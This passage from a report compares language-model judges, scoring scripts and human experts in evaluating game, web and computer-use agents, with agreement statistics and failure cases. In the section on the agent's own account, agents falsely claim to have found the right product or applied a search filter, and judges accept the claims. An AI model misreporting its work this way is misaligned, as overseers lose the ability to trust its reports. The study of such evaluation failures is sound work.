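DeepMind's next testbed is EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one continuous world since 2003. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, still present SIMA 2 as DeepMind's current game-playing agent and describe its play as human-like, but they give no new success rates. They want to use EVE to study memory and planning over weeks, months or even years, starting with an offline copy that has no live players. Play on that timescale is hard to score. Five raters cannot watch a month of it, and it may not be clear whether a trading alliance was a good idea until long after the agent made it. Moufarek and Bolton do not yet explain how they will score an agent in EVE.

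## Test suites scored by language-model judges

DeepMind did not publish how often Gemini's scores for SIMA 2 agreed with people's verdicts. Several public test suites also use a prompted model instead of human raters, and their makers have published comparisons of the model's verdicts with people's. Other researchers have compared model judges and scoring scripts with human experts on the same episodes, mostly for agents that use websites, computers or phones.

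### Minecraft Universe

*MCU*, short for Minecraft Universe, contains 3,452 *atomic tasks*, each with a single goal such as "mine stone". The researchers took tasks from MineDojo and other suites, the Minecraft Wiki and the game's own data. For example, each item the data lists as craftable becomes a crafting task. They removed duplicates (MineDojo had both "build a nether portal" and "make a nether portal") and tasks too hard for human players, such as MineDojo's task of creating a working calculator.

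Atomic tasks can be joined with "and" or "or", as in "Find melon AND mine lodestone". For each task, GPT-4o writes commands that supply the necessary tools, materials and animals. It then checks the commands for mistakes, such as providing only cows for a sheep hunt, and a trial run in the game confirms that they work. Hard versions add distractions. For example, the simple version of sleeping in a bed puts the bed in front of the agent on open ground, while the hard version puts both inside a house. On this task, the score of GROOT, an agent that takes its goal from a video, fell from 0.85 to 0.50, and the agent sometimes opened a chest instead.

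GPT-4o also writes the scoring criteria for each task, under six headings: task progress, action control, use of materials, efficiency, error recognition and creativity. For a house-building task, the progress criteria are walls, a roof and a door. The judge, again GPT-4o, receives one frame in every 30, which is one every 1.5 seconds. Under each heading, it cites evidence from the video and gives a score from 0 to 1.

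Agents earn partial credit on joined tasks. An agent that finds the melon but never mines the lodestone can score 0.5 for progress, whereas completing only half of a sequence would count as failure in SIMA 2's suite.

#### What the 91.5% measures

The abstract of *MCU* reports 91.5% agreement between its GPT-4o judge and human ratings. This figure is the average of six F1 scores, one per criterion, for predicting which of two videos a person preferred. GPT-4o scored 84.0% on task progress, the criterion closest to success. That score was 100% on survival and exploration tasks, 85% on building, 73% on mining and 62% on crafting. MineCLIP averaged 34.6% but equalled GPT-4o on mining, and two open models did better than GPT-4o on crafting.

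Twenty experienced players judged the videos. They could call a pair a tie or say that both attempts were bad, but the researchers tested the model judge only on the 236 pairs with a winner. Its agreement with the players would probably be lower in a comparison of two similar agents, because close pairs would be common and are probably the hardest to judge.

The judge's scores for single videos are better evidence. They agreed with a person's scores almost as closely as two people's scores agreed with each other. Across 227 human ratings, the correlation for progress was 0.78 between the judge and people, and 0.83 between two people scoring the same video. For creativity, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.69.

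#### An agent that never hears the task

MCU-Turbo is a standard selection of 100 tasks. Two of the four agents tested on it are versions of VPT, which receives no instructions, so they serve as a useful but unintended control.

| Agent | Receives the instruction | Task progress, simple | Task progress, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | Yes | 31.4% | 23.1% |
| VPT, trained by imitation | No | 29.1% | 23.0% |
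| VPT, trained to obtain diamonds | No | 25.9% | 21.0% |
| JARVIS-VLA | Yes | 25.6% | 20.9% |

Knowing what to do barely helped STEVE-1 in hard mode. The tasks may have been too difficult for it. But the set-up also puts the relevant animals and materials within reach, so an agent may make some progress on a task just by playing normally. The judge's prompt rules out credit for materials that the system supplied, which removes only part of the problem. Scoring each video against several different instructions, as Lifshitz and colleagues did with STEVE-1, would show how much of the 31.4% depends on the right instruction.

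These percentages are also average progress scores, not success rates.

### PlaySuite

*A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) presents PlaySuite, which covers 5,734 games, whereas MCU covers one. Almost all are small independent games from itch.io, and 104 come from PyWeek, a contest for games written in Python. The agent sees the screen, receives the game's description and any published controls, and has about five minutes of game time to get as far as it can. The game pauses while the agent decides, so slow models don't lose game time.

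The games have no common score. Varghese and colleagues use Qwen3.5-9B as a judge. It receives one frame per second of each video and lists the events it detects and when they occur, rather than rating the video directly. A fixed rule then converts the list into a level by checking this table from the top and stopping at the first match.

| Level | Events required |
|---|---|
| 4, Completed | A victory or completion screen |
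| 3, Substantial | A completed objective or checkpoint, or both a new area and a higher score |
| 2, Partial | A new area or a higher score |
| 1, Minimal | At least two different interactions, with the game clearly responding to the player |
| 0, None | None of these |

A person who disagrees with a level can find the event that produced it. The rule can still assign the wrong level even if the judge makes no mistakes. The rule does not require signs of player control for the higher levels, so an agent that stands still could reach level 2 in a game whose score rises with time. The rule also ignores deaths, although the judge counts them.

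#### How people audit the judge

Varghese and colleagues built a viewer that overlays each video with the agent's responses, its actions and the judge's timestamped findings. A reviewer can go straight to the moment when the score supposedly rose and correct the finding if it did not.

Six people also rated 60 videos without knowing which model was playing. The judge was within one level of a human rating in 90.4% of comparisons, and two humans were within one level of each other in 93.0%. Most runs are near the bottom of the scale, which makes this level of agreement easier to reach. In the main itch.io results without interaction history, no model reached level 2 in more than 19.5% of runs. On runs like these, a judge that always answered "Minimal" would be within one level at least 80% of the time.

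Krippendorff's α, which corrects for agreement by chance, is harder to inflate this way. It is

α = 1 − D_observed/D_expected,

where D is the average squared difference between ratings, first as observed and then as expected by chance. The six people had an α of 0.624, and adding the judge as a seventh rater lowered it only to 0.605. So the judge fits in fairly well with the people, but the people themselves agree only moderately. The choice of model matters too. Gemma-4-31B, which is more than three times as large, was within one level only 77.3% of the time.

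#### Scores, and how many games a ranking needs

Varghese and colleagues tested 14 open models with 2 to 30 billion parameters and left out proprietary systems such as SIMA 2, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest agents would perform. Gemma-4-26B had the best average on itch.io, 1.02 out of 4, when given a record of its last three interactions. When no model had that record, Qwen3-Omni led with 0.84. Most models did worse with the record. Common failures included clicking inaccurately, pressing keys that the game did not use, and repeating an action that had no effect.

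A person would need about 470 hours to watch a full set of itch.io videos. The judge takes about 20 hours on one graphics processor, at a measured speed of 277 videos an hour.

Rankings based on random samples of 50 games had a median correlation of 0.85 with the full ranking of models, but only 49% of them had the same top model. With 2,000 games, the top model still differed in one sample in eight. The same judge produced the full ranking, so this comparison cannot show whether the judge consistently overrates one model's style of play.

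Like Voyager's item counts, PlaySuite's scores cannot measure language conditionality, because every agent gets much the same instruction, which is to make progress.

### A judge that joins the game

Some behaviour never appears in a recording because nothing prompted it. A character in a life simulation may handle insults badly, but a recording won't show this unless someone insults it. To prompt such behaviour, *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues at the game company Krafton, 2026) puts the judge into the world as another character. The test world is a household of five family members, and the 32 criteria include whether a character who agrees to fetch a coffee does so.

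For each criterion, the judge goes through a loop:

1. A model chooses which family member the judge will play. For a criterion about unsafe requests, it would usually choose the child who makes the request.
2. The judge inspects the scene, recent conversations and its notes from earlier attempts. These tools are read-only.
3. It plans a *probe*, meaning something to say or do that should bring about the right situation.
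4. A separate model call, the *gate*, accepts or rejects the probe. The judge may alert a parent that a child is reaching for a knife. It may not warn the child itself, because the parent would then have nothing left to do.
5. The judge carries out the probe and watches both the reply and what the character does next.
6. It returns a verdict of pass, fail or insufficient evidence, or tries another probe.

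To pass, the character must carry out a request, not just agree to it. If it agrees to a request for coffee and then sits down, it fails. Playhouse annotators could see the same failure in a video, but only if someone had made a request.

Ryu and colleagues compared this judge with two that could only read recordings of ordinary sessions. One read the recordings in a single pass, and the other could search them. All three judges used GPT-5.4-mini and the same definitions of pass and fail.

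| Judge | Cases with a pass or fail verdict | Agreement with people | Human passes identified | Human failures identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the recording | 56% | 33% | 64% | 8% |
| Searches the recording | 54% | 40% | 51% | 32% |
| Joins the world | 92% | 70% | 82% | 60% |

The gap was widest for conflict and broken norms, where the online judge agreed with people 96% of the time and the other two 17%. All three did poorly on memory, where even the online judge agreed with people only 33% of the time. The evidence for memory is spread over long histories that no single probe can recreate.

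In the agreement column, "insufficient evidence" counts as wrong, even when the recording contained nothing relevant. Dividing agreement by the share of cases decided gives a rough accuracy for the verdicts each judge returned. This is 76% for the online judge, 74% for the one that searched and 59% for the one that read the record once. The online judge was therefore hardly better at weighing evidence than the judge that searched, and its advantage came from having more evidence.

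It still missed 40% of the failures. Its probes may also be harder for one agent than for another, as live setters' requests were in the Playhouse. The method's main advantage for testing instruction-following in a game may be that the judge can answer an agent that asks "which candle?", which the replayed setters of the Standardised Test Suite could not do.

### Scripts, models and experts on the same episodes

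The most detailed audit, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that use websites. Six experts labeled 1,302 attempts by four agents, and the paper compares their labels with the scores from the benchmarks' own scripts and from 12 model judges. It reports *precision*, the share of passed attempts that succeeded, and *recall*, the share of successful attempts that the scorer passed.

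The scripts had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. GPT-4o, the most precise model judge, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. The scripts therefore wrongly failed about 44% of successful attempts, and GPT-4o wrongly failed about 17%. If 32% of the attempts succeeded, as in a subset that later researchers used, the scripts wrongly passed about 5% of unsuccessful attempts and GPT-4o wrongly passed about 17%.

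A typical script error involved a question about the national park nearest to Maine's largest city. The agent replied in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. That would have satisfied anyone asking the question, but the script marked the answer wrong because it accepted only the park's name.

Newer judges are stricter. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested recent models on 292 of the same attempts and found precision of 77% to 89% but recall of 35% to 65%, similar to the scripts' results. These judges received no screenshots and only part of the agent's reasoning, so missing evidence may explain some of their strictness. A small model built to return decisions directly was more lenient, with 65% precision and 88% recall.

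Other audits also found that scripts reject successful attempts. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) checked OSWorld-Verified, a suite of tasks on a desktop computer. People found no failures among the attempts the scripts had passed. Among those the scripts had failed, one annotator found 37 real successes and another found 35, with 34 in common. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), a model judge chose the best of several attempts at each task. Its accuracy was 78.4% when scored by OSWorld's scripts. People then examined the 35 choices the scripts had rejected and found only 12 real mistakes by the judge, which raised its accuracy to 92.8%. Nobody re-examined the choices the scripts had accepted, so the new figure could be slightly too high.

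In games, scripts can be much more accurate than model judges. In *SWE-Game*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people label behaviours in 100 games built by coding agents. Programs that ran the games and read their internal state reached a balanced accuracy of 92.59%, against 78.41% for a model that watched video. A video may show spikes that look right even though the player can walk through them unharmed, whereas a program can steer the player into the spikes and read the health counter. These tests evaluated the games rather than the players, and each coding agent had to label objects such as the player and the hazards so that the programs could find them. Commercial games lack these labels, so SIMA's developers had to read text off the screen.

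Some of the worst results for model judges come from robot simulators. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), the observer model in the simulator RoboTwin 2.0 marked 61 of 101 failed runs as successful.

### Errors in ranking and errors in training

Under the scorer-error formula given earlier, mistakes that affect every agent equally do not change the agents' ranking. In the audit by Lù and colleagues, mistakes affected some agents more than others. The table gives success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks.

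| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL. The scripts and the judge both ranked Qwen higher, for different reasons. The scripts missed far more of GPT-4o's successes than of Qwen's, while the judge overrated Qwen by 19 points and GPT-4o by eight. Although the judge also ran on GPT-4o, it did not favour the GPT-4o agent. The percentages are consistent with about 78 attempts per agent, so each reversal depends on two or three attempts, but the 19-point overestimate is too large to dismiss as noise.

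*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* examined which measures of a judge predict how well it ranks agents. On its recordings of phone agents, judges with higher accuracy, balanced accuracy or F1 ranked the agents more faithfully, but precision had no such association. A judge can be very precise by passing only the most obvious successes, which could distort the ranking if agents differ in how obvious their successes are.

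For training, precision matters more. Suppose developers collect 1,000 attempts, of which 320 succeeded, and train a new agent on the attempts that a scorer passes. At the error rates Lù and colleagues found, the developers would keep the following attempts.

| Scorer | Attempts kept | Real successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 214 | 179 | 35 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 381 | 266 | 115 |

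The judge gives the agent 50% more successes to copy than the stricter scorer does, but also more than three times as many failures. Developers can make up for missed successes by collecting more attempts, but this would not reduce the proportion of failures among the examples the agent copies. Gumbsch and colleagues' robot experiment, described earlier, also favoured the stricter scorer.

Overall accuracy is still useful for choosing a reward model. When the phone researchers trained agents with different judges, the agents trained with more accurate judges performed better.

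### Where the judges go wrong

#### Events between frames

A judge that samples frames can miss whatever happens between them. If a notice stays on screen for half a second, sampling one frame per second catches it half the time, and MCU's rate of one frame every 1.5 seconds catches it a third of the time. This may contribute to MCU's low score on crafting, which often depends on a quick click in a menu, although the researchers did not test other sampling rates.

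*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* found that giving judges 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised their accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model. With the total number of pixels held constant, judges were 3 to 4 points less accurate with 192 tiny screenshots than with 48 larger ones. The best judge reached 90.9% accuracy with a plain prompt and 48 screenshots, and more elaborate methods did not consistently beat that. Games may need more frames, because phone screens mostly change when the user acts, while a deer in Valheim moves on its own.

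#### The agent's own account

Web judges usually read the agent's reasoning along with its actions, and they tend to accept that reasoning as true. In one case from Lù and colleagues, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened one from the first row and wrote that it had found the right item, and the judge agreed. In another case, after several failed attempts, the agent claimed to have applied a search filter, and the judge repeated the claim.

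Giving a GPT-4o mini judge a screenshot of the final page along with the agent's reasoning raised its precision only from 60.7% to 64.5%. Hiding the reasoning is not clearly better, since including it slightly improved accuracy for one model in the phone study. The judges in MCU and PlaySuite receive the video without the agent's commentary, so the commentary cannot mislead them.

A stronger remedy is to let the judge inspect the environment itself. *AJ-Bench* (2026) gave judges tools to act in the environment after the attempt, such as by looking something up. Over 155 tasks in web search, data systems and graphical interfaces, these judges consistently did better than judges that only read the record. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites about 90% agreement with experts for judges that work as agents and about 70% for simple prompts. In a game, such a judge could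 open the inventory and count the carbon. The developers would have to save the game at the end of each attempt and keep the judge from changing what it was about to inspect.

#### Damage that no criterion mentions

A judge with a list of criteria is unlikely to report damage that the list omits, such as a trampled farm. MCU's action-control heading covers unrelated actions, including destroying things, but the task-progress score leaves them out. PlaySuite's rule does not cover damage at all.

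Judges do not yet detect damage well when asked about it directly. Lù and colleagues asked judges whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could cause unintended side effects. GPT-4o mini caught between 32% and 76% of the real side effects, depending on which version of the final page it saw, but experts found side effects in only 6.5% to 7.2% of the attempts it flagged. Penalising every flagged attempt would therefore mostly penalise harmless ones. Flagging attempts almost at random would give the same pattern if about 7% of all attempts had side effects.

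Narrower questions may be easier for a judge to answer. For example, BASALT's organisers asked human judges "Did the player harm the village?", which tells them what to look for. If a program can read the game's state, it could compare the village before and after the attempt, and the judge would only have to decide whether the changes count as harm.

#### Instructions with two fair readings

Ambiguity caused some of the scripts' mistakes on OSWorld-Verified. In one case, the agent added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the script checked only column C. In another, a user wanted the browser in Korean, and the agent changed the setting with typed commands instead of through the menus. The instruction allowed either method, but the script marked the attempt as a failure.

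Model judges can accept alternatives like these, but the scoring prompt can also restrict them to one reading of an ambiguous task. One of MCU's example tasks is "Find melon AND mine lodestone OR craft a wooden pickaxe". Under its scoring prompt, an agent can complete the task by doing either the first two parts or only the third, so an agent that only crafts the pickaxe gets full marks. The task could also mean that the agent must find the melon and either mine lodestone or craft the pickaxe, in which case the same agent would get half marks.

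Audits tend to hide ambiguous cases. The experts working with Lù and colleagues discussed ambiguous attempts until they agreed on a label, and the phone study's annotators did much the same. A judge that followed the reading they rejected then counts as wrong. Keeping each expert's first answer, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for attempts where those answers differed, would show how much of its error comes from ambiguity, but not which reading the user had in mind.
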